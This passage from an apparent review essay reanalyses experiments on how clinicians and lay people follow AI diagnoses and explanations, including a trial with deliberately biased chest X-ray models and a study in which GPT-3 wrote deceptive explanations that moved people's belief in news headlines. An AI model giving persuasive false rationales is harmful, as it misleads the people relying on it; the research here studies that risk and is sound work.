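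Accuracy fell further when the AI was wrong than it rose when the AI was right, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, emphasises in the university's press release, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026). But people also had more wrong suggestions to disagree with, so the larger fall does not mean that they followed wrong suggestions more readily. If lay people were about 70% accurate on both sets of photographs, they initially disagreed with 30% of the right suggestions and 70% of the wrong ones. With text, the net movement towards the AI was then 13.4 / 30 = 45% of disagreements when it was right and 21.1 / 70 = 30% when it was wrong. For the prediction alone, the figures are 29% and 21%. The photographs the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people, but the pattern would reverse only if their unaided accuracy on those was below about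 38%. Lay people, like the neurosurgeons, were therefore probably somewhat selective about which suggestions they followed.

### Nobody rated plausibility case by case

The four kinds of assistance rank in the same order whether the AI was right or wrong, with the prediction alone moving participants least and text moving them most. If plausibility followed the same order, the results would fit a monotone relation between plausibility and acceptance well. Xu and colleagues believe that text was the most convincing because it links visible features to a diagnosis in a fluent story, while a heatmap needs interpreting. But they did not measure how convincing each kind was, and ranking the explanations by how many people followed them would be circular.

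Participants rated the explanations only once, after all 12 photographs. They rated their agreement with four statements, including that the explanations helped them make the final decision and that the explanations were satisfying. None of the statements was about whether an explanation was convincing or reasonable, and a single set of ratings cannot be used to link particular explanations to particular decisions.

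The comparison with the prediction alone is also limited because that group had no explanation to find plausible or implausible. Comparing text with heatmaps addresses the question more directly, but those differences are smaller and also not significant (4.1 points when the AI was right and 5.6 when it was wrong). Text also differs from heatmaps in ways other than plausibility. It takes less effort to use, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have given the text a confident tone.

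The text probably still seemed plausible to these readers, because they had just learned the ABCDE rule and GPT-4V had been told to follow the same rule. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma and noted that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A beginner who checked this against the photograph would see an odd-looking mole and recognize the reason from the tutorial.

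However, lay people's confidence in their answers rose by 1.9 points both with text and with the prediction alone, so these ratings are not evidence that text was especially convincing.

### Low-quality text and the claim about vague explanations

Three dermatologists scored every heatmap, set of similar images and text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, given the photograph, and for usefulness, meaning how much it could support a diagnosis. Explanations that averaged at least 3 on both counted as high quality, and the rest as low quality. The dermatologists agreed only moderately. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.42 for accuracy and 0.37 for usefulness.

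When the AI was right but the explanation was low-quality, lay people's accuracy rose by about 11 points more with text than with heatmaps, and about 9 points more than with similar images. The preprint and its supplement give different p-values for these comparisons, but all are below 0.05. When explanations were high-quality, text had no clear advantage over either. Xu and colleagues conclude that lay people trusted text even when it was low-quality.

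Press reports make a claim that is not in the preprint. Zewe writes that non-experts "found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic", and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that vague rationales were "often judged more convincing". In the study, lay people did not rate individual explanations. The dermatologists scored accuracy and usefulness rather than vagueness, so an explanation could get a low score for being specific and wrong.

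The closest result in the preprint is a comparison between low-quality and high-quality text, which the preprint does not discuss. The summed coefficients of the statistical model in the supplement show that when the AI was right, accuracy rose by about 10 points more with low-quality text than with high-quality text. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that this difference just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the AI was wrong, the difference was only about 1 point. So lay people may have followed right suggestions more often when the text was poor, but there is no sign that they did so with wrong suggestions.

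Even the 10-point difference may have nothing to do with the text. The researchers randomized the kind of explanation but not its quality, so good and poor texts accompanied different photographs. GPT-4V probably wrote poorer reasons for melanomas that lacked the usual warning signs. Lay people would also find those melanomas hard to diagnose, so more of them would start with a wrong answer that they could then change.

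### Physicians and wrong suggestions

Without help, physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. The AI raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average. The rise was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with text (17.7 points), the reverse of the order among lay people, though the difference is not significant. When the AI was wrong, it changed their accuracy by 0 to 2.1 points, depending on the kind of assistance.

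Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". The idea is reasonable, since a physician can check an explanation against other knowledge, while a lay person may have little to check it against. But physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could have fallen by only 11.5 points even if they had adopted every wrong suggestion, whereas lay people's accuracy could have fallen by about 70 points.

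A rough calculation gives the accuracy physicians would have lost to wrong suggestions if they were not resilient at all. Their average rise of 21.5 points came almost entirely from right suggestions. These made up about four fifths of the total, so accuracy on them rose by about 27 points. Physicians had initially been wrong in 88.5% of cases, so they adopted the AI's diagnosis in about 27 / 88.5 = 30% of the cases where it could correct them. If they had adopted wrong diagnoses just as readily, they would have lost 30% of the 11.5% they initially got right, or about 3.5 points. The observed effects are not much smaller, and each comes from about 19 physicians, who each saw only two or three wrong suggestions.

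Accuracy also doesn't reflect most cases in which a physician might accept a wrong suggestion. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician first writes "ringworm", and the AI suggests pityriasis rosea, another rash. If the physician switches to pityriasis rosea, accuracy doesn't change, because the first answer was wrong too. With unaided accuracy at 11.5%, most switches to a wrong diagnosis would be from another wrong diagnosis. The lay task had only two possible answers, so every switch changed accuracy.

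The physicians typed a diagnosis both before and after seeing the AI's output, so the researchers could count how often they switched to a wrong answer from the AI. But the preprint reports only accuracy, so it does not establish that physicians accepted fewer wrong suggestions than lay people.

The low starting accuracy is mostly due to the difficulty of the task. In an earlier experiment with similar photographs, even board-certified dermatologists included the right diagnosis among their top three only 38% of the time, and primary care physicians did so 16% of the time (Groh et al., 2024, *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*).

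Explanations can also help experts on an easier task. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an average accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Accuracy improved for 34 of them and worsened for 20. The primary care physicians' smaller gain with text therefore does not generalize to all experts.

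### Medical students on the same task

Medical students are a better comparison for the physicians than lay people are, because students and physicians saw the same photographs and answered the same open question. Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if they gave no right answers on the photographs the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), and 7.3 points lower among participants who said they knew more about skin disease.

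This definition doesn't distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still have about a three in four chance of misdiagnosing every photograph the AI got wrong, and so of counting as deferential. For a lay person with 70% accuracy and two wrong suggestions, the chance is only 9%. The measure is therefore fairly informative for the melanoma task but not for the physicians' task.

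Students would probably be more "deferential" than physicians simply because they know less. Among people who ignored the AI, a difference in unaided accuracy between 8% and 11.5% would be enough to produce a gap of about 7 points. The finding that deferential participants were less accurate before seeing the AI's output has the same problem, because it follows partly from how "deferential" is defined.

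According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a release from Xu's department, resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The estimates in the preprint's supplement show a less consistent pattern. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, the deferential share was 4 points lower at five to ten years, 16 points lower at ten to twenty, and 3 points lower above twenty. Only the 16-point difference is significant.

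### Seeing the AI's answer first

Someone who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion may start from that answer and adjust too little. Xu and colleagues therefore compared showing the answer before and after people formed an opinion, again using the deferential share. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians.

Among lay people, the deferential share was 7 to 10 points higher when the AI came first, for all four kinds of assistance. None of these differences is significant on its own, but they come from separate groups of people and are all in the same direction, so it makes sense to average them. The average is about 9 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 to 15. Seeing the AI first probably made lay people more likely to follow it. The difference was smallest for text, but similar to the others.

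For physicians, the same calculation gives about 8 points, with an interval from −1 to 17. Xu told Columbia DBMI that text shown first "produced particularly strong deference" among physicians. The raw difference for text was 19 points, but adjusting for other characteristics reduces it to 12, with an interval from −4 to 29. There was no difference for the prediction alone. Text may therefore influence physicians more when they have not yet made a diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because there were about 19 physicians per group and most of them would count as deferential on this measure anyway.

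## Clinicians reading X-rays with sound and faulty explanations

If acceptance rises with plausibility, a visibly bad explanation should make people less willing to follow the AI. One of the interviewed neurosurgeons described reacting this way when a heatmap's colour lay outside the tumour. The idea can be checked more broadly against three experiments in which participants read medical images with explanations that were sometimes plainly wrong.

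### Heatmaps that highlighted bones

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023, published in *JAMA*) reports the best-known trial, which involved 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. These physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot do their job. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

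According to The Hospitalist, clinicians judged nine cases, the first two without help, the next six with an AI's predictions and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. In three of the six AI cases the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

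The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases. One model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, another always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third always rated COPD as highly likely when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician encountered only one of these biases and saw standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

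The heatmaps showed the biases. For pneumonia, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia detector, so its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Such a heatmap is faithful but implausible, like the earlier example of colour on a scanner label. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the fault obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model once they saw it.

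Without AI, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The AI changed their accuracy as follows, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions clearly made clinicians' diagnoses worse, mostly by lowering specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly cleared of it. This is consistent with clinicians following models that predicted disease too often.

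Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval is too wide to establish that explanations did not help, although many reports of the trial conclude that. The heatmaps could have removed almost two thirds of the 11.3-point loss or added about a quarter to it. With the standard model, heatmaps brought an extra 1.5 points, which is also within the margin of error. Both differences are in the direction expected from a rising acceptance curve, since sensible heatmaps went with slightly more benefit from good advice and absurd ones with slightly less harm from bad advice.

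Still, clinicians who saw the absurd heatmaps lost 9.1 points of accuracy. The AI therefore probably kept most of its influence on them, even with an explanation that should have eliminated it.

### Why the absurd heatmaps changed so little

The clinicians may not have noticed anything wrong. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. They therefore had little reason to look for a pattern. The heatmap was also only one of many items in the case they had to read. If they barely looked at it, they did not judge whether it was plausible, so the trial provides no evidence about explanations that people judge implausible.

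Alternatively, they may have noticed the fault and followed the prediction anyway. Pneumonia is a reasonable suspicion in an 85-year-old with respiratory failure, and a doctor who thinks the heatmap is nonsense may still think the AI is usually right. The neurosurgeons who gave almost every heatmap a low rating still agreed with the AI most of the time. Similarly, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues as an example of clinicians expressing scepticism about AI advice but still relying on it.

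Even specialists can find a suggestion hard to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was an AI's help. When the suggested rating was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. If clinicians in the *JAMA* trial noticed the bad heatmaps and still accepted the predictions, the acceptance curve is nearly flat for the least plausible explanations.

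Alternatively, the clinicians may have seen the colours but not known how to interpret them. Jabbour favours something like this, saying that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Someone who thinks heatmaps are always a bit imprecise could attribute yellow on the collarbones to the software and not recognise it as evidence about the prediction.

Asking clinicians to rate the plausibility of each heatmap would have helped to separate these possibilities. High or middling ratings would suggest that they missed the fault, and low ratings from clinicians who still accepted the AI's suggestion would show that they had noticed it. To find out whether clinicians understood heatmaps, the researchers would also have had to ask them what the colours meant.

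Another way to protect clinicians from wrong predictions is to withhold them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. Their treatment decisions were 55% accurate when they saw inaccurate predictions and 62% accurate when the system withheld them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians also missed more cases that needed treatment when predictions were withheld. Even a perfectly effective warning heatmap might produce a gain too small for a trial of this size to detect, because it would have much the same effect as withholding the prediction.

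### Separating the explanation from the advice

The *JAMA* trial paired absurd heatmaps only with the biased model, so it could not show whether a bad explanation would also lead clinicians to reject good advice. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this and also tried text explanations, which Jabbour and colleagues had suggested might be easier to understand than images.

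The participants were 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with an AI's advice: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a text explanation and 20 with both. The text came from a model trained on sentences in radiologists' reports. On every X-ray the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same image classifier gave all the advice.

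Three radiologists had judged beforehand whether each suggested finding was present. They also scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for correctness, based on how correctly it accounted for the advice if the advice was right, or how correctly it pointed to signs that would be relevant to the suggested finding if the advice was wrong. A heatmap over a hazy patch could therefore score well as an explanation of "pneumonia" even if the patient did not have it.

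Kayser and colleagues distinguish this correctness from plausibility. But a high score means that an expert looked at the X-ray and found the explanation reasonable, which is close to a radiologist's judgement of plausibility. The participants may have judged the explanations differently, particularly the text, because spotting a false claim about an X-ray takes some skill.

Splitting the scores at the median gives four combinations.

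| AI's advice | Explanation scored low | Explanation scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Revealing": a poor explanation can expose the error | "Misleading": with text, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation |
| Right | "Confusing": with text, accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps and 5.7 points higher than with both | "Convincing": participants were most likely to answer "definitely present" |

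Participants were in effect agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, so their accuracy shows how often they agreed with it, as it did for the neurosurgeons. As explanation scores rose, accuracy rose when the advice was right and fell when it was wrong. Agreement therefore rose with the score in both cases, as we would expect if people respond to plausibility.

Some of this pattern could come from the X-rays themselves. A wrong suggestion of pneumonia tends to come with a convincing heatmap when something in the X-ray resembles pneumonia, and participants might agree with the AI on such an X-ray even without a heatmap. But when right advice came with a poor heatmap, or wrong advice with a good one, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than on comparable X-rays shown without heatmaps (p < 0.05). The heatmaps therefore seem to have put people off right advice, drawn them towards wrong advice,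 or both.

The *JAMA* result is consistent with this, since its interval of −2.7 to 7.2 includes an effect of 4.9 points. There are also reasons to expect a larger effect in the study by Kayser and colleagues, which admitted only people who had passed a screening with three X-rays, promised double pay to the best fifth, and asked after every case how useful the explanation had been. Someone who has to rate a heatmap will look at it more carefully than a doctor on a busy ward. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Khera and colleagues, in an editorial published with the *JAMA* trial, expected time pressure to make matters worse.

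The usefulness ratings are further evidence that people can notice a bad heatmap and act on it. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heatmaps as more useful the less correct the radiologists had found them. This makes sense because the question was whether the explanation had helped them decide if the AI was right, and an absurd heatmap can help a great deal with that. Usefulness ratings therefore cannot stand in for plausibility ratings. Researchers who treated the two as equivalent would count these heatmaps as good and conclude that good explanations lead people to reject the AI's advice.

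### Why poor text worked better than poor heatmaps

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its explanations were text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other three conditions. When the advice was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, because agreeing more often raises accuracy on the 70% of X-rays where the AI is right and lowers it on the other 30%. Lay people judging skin photographs also shifted their judgments most towards the AI's when given text explanations.

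Explanation scores affected agreement less with text than with heatmaps. One possible reason is that participants could see a misplaced patch of colour at a glance but had to check a sentence against the X-ray. They may also have agreed with the text model because they liked it more. On average they ranked it first and heatmaps last, below no explanation, and they guessed that the heatmap model was 17% less accurate than the text model. People who trust a system more in general will accept more of its suggestions, whatever they think of a particular explanation. The study cannot separate the effect of this general trust from that of local trust, which is trust in a single suggestion.

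Adding a heatmap to text seems to have helped. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, participants who saw both text and a heatmap were more accurate than those who saw no explanation, by 4.3 or 6.3 points (the paper gives both figures). This gain remained significant after correction for multiple tests, though some of the other results did not.

The study does not establish the shape of the curve. Kayser and colleagues fitted a model in which the log-odds of a correct answer are linear in the explanation score. For each combination of explanation type and advice correctness, the fitted line can only rise, fall or stay flat, so the model could not have revealed a dip in the middle. The scores are averages of three seven-point ratings, so they have enough levels for the isotonic regression described earlier. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the AI's advice,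 so the study measures how often they agreed with it, but not how often they changed their answers because of it.

Later work gives less reason to think that clinicians can use explanations to catch errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* notes that clinicians generally rate heatmaps well, but that the most rigorous studies, including the neurosurgeon survey, report different results.

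Even a clinician who always distrusts implausible heatmaps may not benefit. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that the relation between a heatmap's plausibility and whether the prediction was correct varied by hospital, and for one type of network it reversed between hospitals. Distrusting implausible heatmaps could therefore help a doctor catch errors at one hospital but lead them to reject good predictions at another.

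### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The explanations in *Fool Me Once?* came from a small model trained for the purpose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4, which can write a much longer argument, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In late 2025 they asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their diagnoses, as the physicians in the dermatology study did.

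The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output:

- **Standard output:** a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning.
- **Differential diagnosis:** the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each.
- **Chain of thought:** one diagnosis with a step-by-step account of the reasons for it.

The radiologists' accuracy rose most with the chain of thought. The table also shows agreement with the AI, which the paper calls adherence.

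| | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first answer), 80% (any of five) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone (points) | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Adherence, diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Adherence, diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
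| Adherence, diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Adherence, diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw this reasoning followed wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw a differential diagnosis, but about as often as those who saw the standard output, roughly 30% of the time. If they had used the reasoning to catch mistakes, they should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses than the standard-output group, which saw almost no reasoning.

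The percentages and group sizes imply that 340 of 460 answers (73.9%) matched a correct AI diagnosis with the chain of thought, compared with 320 of 480 (66.7%) with the standard output. This 7.2-point gap equals the gap in accuracy between the two groups, so the whole advantage came from matching the AI when it was right, and none of it from overruling the AI when it was wrong.

More than half of that advantage arose because the AI was right about one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. If the standard output had also been right 80% of the time, and radiologists had followed it at the same rate as before, the share of matches with a right diagnosis would have been 71.1%. The remaining advantage of about 2.8 points would come from radiologists being more willing to follow right diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues controlled for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were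 correct and still found a significant advantage for the chain of thought (p = 0.016). The advantage was no longer significant when they compared only cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though few cases remained.

The experiment is too small to tell whether the chain of thought helped radiologists check GPT-4's diagnoses better or mildly persuaded them to accept those diagnoses. Persuasion alone could have improved their accuracy, because GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the groups, so following it more often would have helped on average. But purely persuasive text should also have made radiologists follow wrong diagnoses more often, and there is no clear sign that this happened. They followed 28% of all the wrong diagnoses with the standard output and 30% with the chain of thought. The margin of error on this difference is at least 12 points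 either way, and the two formats were wrong about partly different cases.

This fits a broader pattern. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier clinical studies that almost any kind of explanation can change how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but does not necessarily make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

The figures for the differential diagnosis are harder to interpret. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. They say they measured adherence against the first diagnosis on the list, which was right in 13 cases. But the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of answers from 30 radiologists if 13 cases were right, though they do if 16 were, which is the number of cases with the right diagnosis anywhere on the list. If the researchers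 counted a match with any of the five diagnoses as adherence, adherence to wrong advice would be high partly because there were more ways to match it.

### Errors in the reasoning

In the chain-of-thought group, judging from the counts, eight of the AI's 16 correct diagnoses appear to have come with reasoning that contained an error. Radiologists followed these slightly more often than the eight with correct reasoning (94.0% against 90.8%). With the other two formats, radiologists followed correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was wrong, by 9 and 13 percentage points.

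None of these differences is good evidence about plausibility. The researchers did not assign errors at random, so the faulty and sound explanations belong to different patients, and the standard output included only two correct diagnoses with a faulty explanation. An error also does not necessarily make an explanation implausible. A radiologist might miss it, or might see that one of six steps is wrong but the other five are enough to support the diagnosis. The 94% therefore does not prove that the radiologists were uncritical.

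A study of insulin dosing comes closer to isolating the effect of a bad explanation. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, made faulty explanations by randomly shuffling the factors behind a recommended dose and the contribution of each. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The benefit clinicians had gained from good explanations shrank with the faulty ones and sometimes became a loss, especially for junior doctors. But the test had only eight clinicians and ten cases, and its measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence, so the drop could mean that doctors abandoned good doses or that they kept them but felt less sure.

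### The low end of the acceptance curve

People still accept AI suggestions when the explanations are bad. In the *JAMA* trial, most of the harm from biased predictions remained even when heatmaps highlighted the wrong parts of the body, and Spitzer and colleagues found high adherence to correct diagnoses even when the AI's reasoning was faulty. People can apparently accept a suggestion for reasons unrelated to its explanation, such as the AI's track record or their own reading of the scan. The curve of acceptance against plausibility therefore seems to start well above zero.

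A relation is monotone if acceptance never falls as plausibility rises, so acceptance can start high or stay flat for a stretch. If clinicians ignored the difference between a terrible heatmap and a merely poor one, for example, designers would gain little acceptance by improving the terrible one to merely poor, but the relation could still be monotone. It would not be monotone if a less plausible explanation produced more acceptance than a more plausible one. Among the radiologists, adherence was higher with a wrong explanation than with a right one in three of five comparisons: for right diagnoses with the chain of thought, and for wrong diagnoses with each of the other two formats. But the right and wrong explanations belonged to different patients, and a wrong explanation is not always less plausible than a right one.

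The main comparison in the *JAMA* trial could not have contradicted monotonicity either, because it was between an absurd heatmap and no heatmap, and having no explanation is not a level of plausibility. If people are impressed that the system offers any explanation, an absurd heatmap might lower acceptance relative to a sensible one and still leave it as high as with no heatmap. *Fool Me Once?* did compare better and worse explanations, and agreement rose with their quality, more steeply for heatmaps than for text.

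## Experiments with deceptive and misleading text explanations

In most of the studies of X-rays and scans, the sound and faulty explanations belonged to different patients. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily with text, because a language model can generate arguments for either answer to the same question, and they can randomly assign who reads which argument. Three recent experiments had people read such arguments about news headlines, medical exam questions and everyday situations. None varied plausibility alone, though one came fairly close.

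### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 people in the United States judge 20 news headlines each. For every headline, participants went through three steps:

1. Rate it from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true").
2. See an AI's verdict that it was true or false. About half of these verdicts were deliberately wrong.
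3. Revise the first rating or leave it alone.

The researchers randomly assigned 289 participants to see only the verdict and 300 to see the verdict with an explanation. GPT-3, an older language model, wrote the explanations by completing the phrase "This is true because" or "This is false because". For example, one true headline reported that Joe Biden had visited US troops in Poland, and the explanation for the wrong verdict claimed that he had only visited troops in Germany.

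The coefficients of the published regression give these average ratings:

| Headline | AI's verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict and explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "False" (right) | 1.68 | 1.61 | −0.07 |
| False | "True" (wrong) | 2.39 | 2.64 | +0.25 |
| True | "True" (right) | 3.62 | 3.77 | +0.15 |
| True | "False" (wrong) | 2.61 | 2.36 | −0.25 |

In every row, adding an explanation moved belief further towards the AI's verdict, by a quarter of a point when the verdict was wrong. The paper reports larger figures, 0.32 for false headlines (p = 0.009) and 0.72 for true ones, but these are interaction coefficients, which measure differences between differences. On false headlines, wrong verdicts produced ratings 0.71 points higher than right verdicts when shown alone and 1.03 points higher when shown with an explanation, a difference of 0.32. The corresponding difference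 for true headlines is 0.40, and the reported 0.72 is the sum of 0.32 and 0.40.

The verdict alone therefore had about 70% as much influence as the verdict and explanation together. This fits the clinical studies, in which people often followed the AI even when its explanation was poor.

Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. Ratings of false headlines changed by an average of 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one, and ratings of true headlines by 0.54 and 0.94. But participants' first ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale, so honest explanations had less room to move them. If nearly all the changes were towards the AI's verdict, the first ratings averaged about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.25 for true ones. On that assumption, each change can be expressed as a share of the distance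 from the first rating to the AI's end of the scale, a measure similar to weight of advice. The share is 39% with honest explanations and 23% with deceptive ones for false headlines, and 31% and 42% for true headlines. Deceptive explanations had no consistent advantage on this measure.

The study's preprint, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also covers 610 people who judged trivia statements instead of headlines. The AI's wrong verdicts on false trivia raised belief by 1.19 points compared with its right ones, and explanations added only 0.01. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing about trivia because less is at stake. Participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines. Someone with no opinion may accept the AI's verdict whether or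 not it comes with an explanation.

People who said they knew more about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. This seems to contradict the idea that knowledge protects people from bad explanations, but participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel better informed.

### Logically valid and invalid explanations

In a second analysis, Danry and colleagues come closer to comparing levels of plausibility by separating logically valid explanations from invalid ones. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is true. The researchers classified each explanation themselves by breaking it into premises and a conclusion.

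They report that belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid deceptive explanations than with valid ones (p = 0.02). On true headlines, validity made no significant difference. They suggest that some participants noticed when an explanation did not support its verdict. If so, the result is consistent with acceptance rising with plausibility, since people moved less towards the AI when its reasoning was visibly worse.

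The 0.35 is another interaction coefficient. The underlying averages are 2.58 with valid explanations and 2.35 with invalid ones, a difference of 0.23 points. For true headlines, the averages are 2.48 and 2.46.

Even these averages are doubtful. The paper says the analysis uses only the 6,000 ratings from people who saw explanations, but the table lists all 11,780 ratings. People who saw deceptive explanations of false headlines gave an average rating of 2.64, which is too high to be the combined average of the valid group (2.58) and the invalid group (2.35). The analysis therefore seems to include people who saw no explanation. Most of the numbers fit if it counted verdicts without explanations as valid explanations. In that case, the valid explanations of false headlines would have an average of about 3.1, and the true gap between valid and invalid would be about 0.8 points. Invalid explanations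 would then have had about the same effect as no explanation (2.35 against 2.39).

A larger gap would still not show that validity caused it, because the researchers did not assign validity at random. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so its validity was the same for everyone who saw it. Of the 11 false headlines, four had valid deceptive explanations and seven had invalid ones. One of the four said that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it. The seven included stories that Biden's administration had begged Donald Trump for the nuclear codes and that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. Most people would find these two harder to believe than the Musk headline, whatever the AI said about them.

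The existing data could be used to check this. Participants rated every headline before seeing the verdict, so an analysis could compare how much each person's rating changed, using the people who saw only verdicts as a control group for the same headlines.

Validity is also different from plausibility, and nobody asked participants how convincing they found the explanations. For a true headline about Florida's House passing a bill to create an election police force, the deceptive explanation said the House had not passed such a bill. This is valid only because it repeats the verdict that the headline is false. Another explanation, classed as invalid, supported a story that Biden had no nuclear launch codes by saying he had no access to the procedures for ordering a strike. Many readers would consider that a relevant reason. Without ratings from participants or similar people, we do not know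 whether the valid explanations were more plausible on average, or by how much.

The 2024 preprint includes an analysis that uses a graded score. GPT-4 split each deceptive explanation into separate claims and estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely the public would be to think that each claim supported the verdict. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 1.26 points more belief in false headlines (p < 0.001). For true headlines, the coefficient is −1.36, which Danry and colleagues describe as a fall in belief. But if it is an interaction coefficient like the others, belief fell by only about 0.1 points (1.26 − 1.36).

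This score is close to the judgement that matters here, but it comes from a language model and still varies between headlines rather than within them. The regression fits a straight line, so it could not have detected a dip. One result in the preprint hints that more elaborate explanations can backfire. The longer the deceptive explanation of a true headline, the more people went on believing the headline.

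The study measured belief in the headlines throughout, rather than acceptance of the AI's verdicts. After a wrong verdict with an explanation, participants gave false headlines an average rating of 2.64, still on the "false" side of the scale. Many participants must have moved towards the AI's verdict without adopting it. The study recorded ratings before and after the verdict, so counting the people who crossed the midpoint would be a reasonable measure of switching.

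### Medical students and exam questions

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, recorded medical students' choices between answers, which are easier to interpret as acceptance. They randomly divided 111 students, who had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical rotations, into three groups of 37. All the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no explanations, one had correct AI-generated explanations and one had misleading ones.

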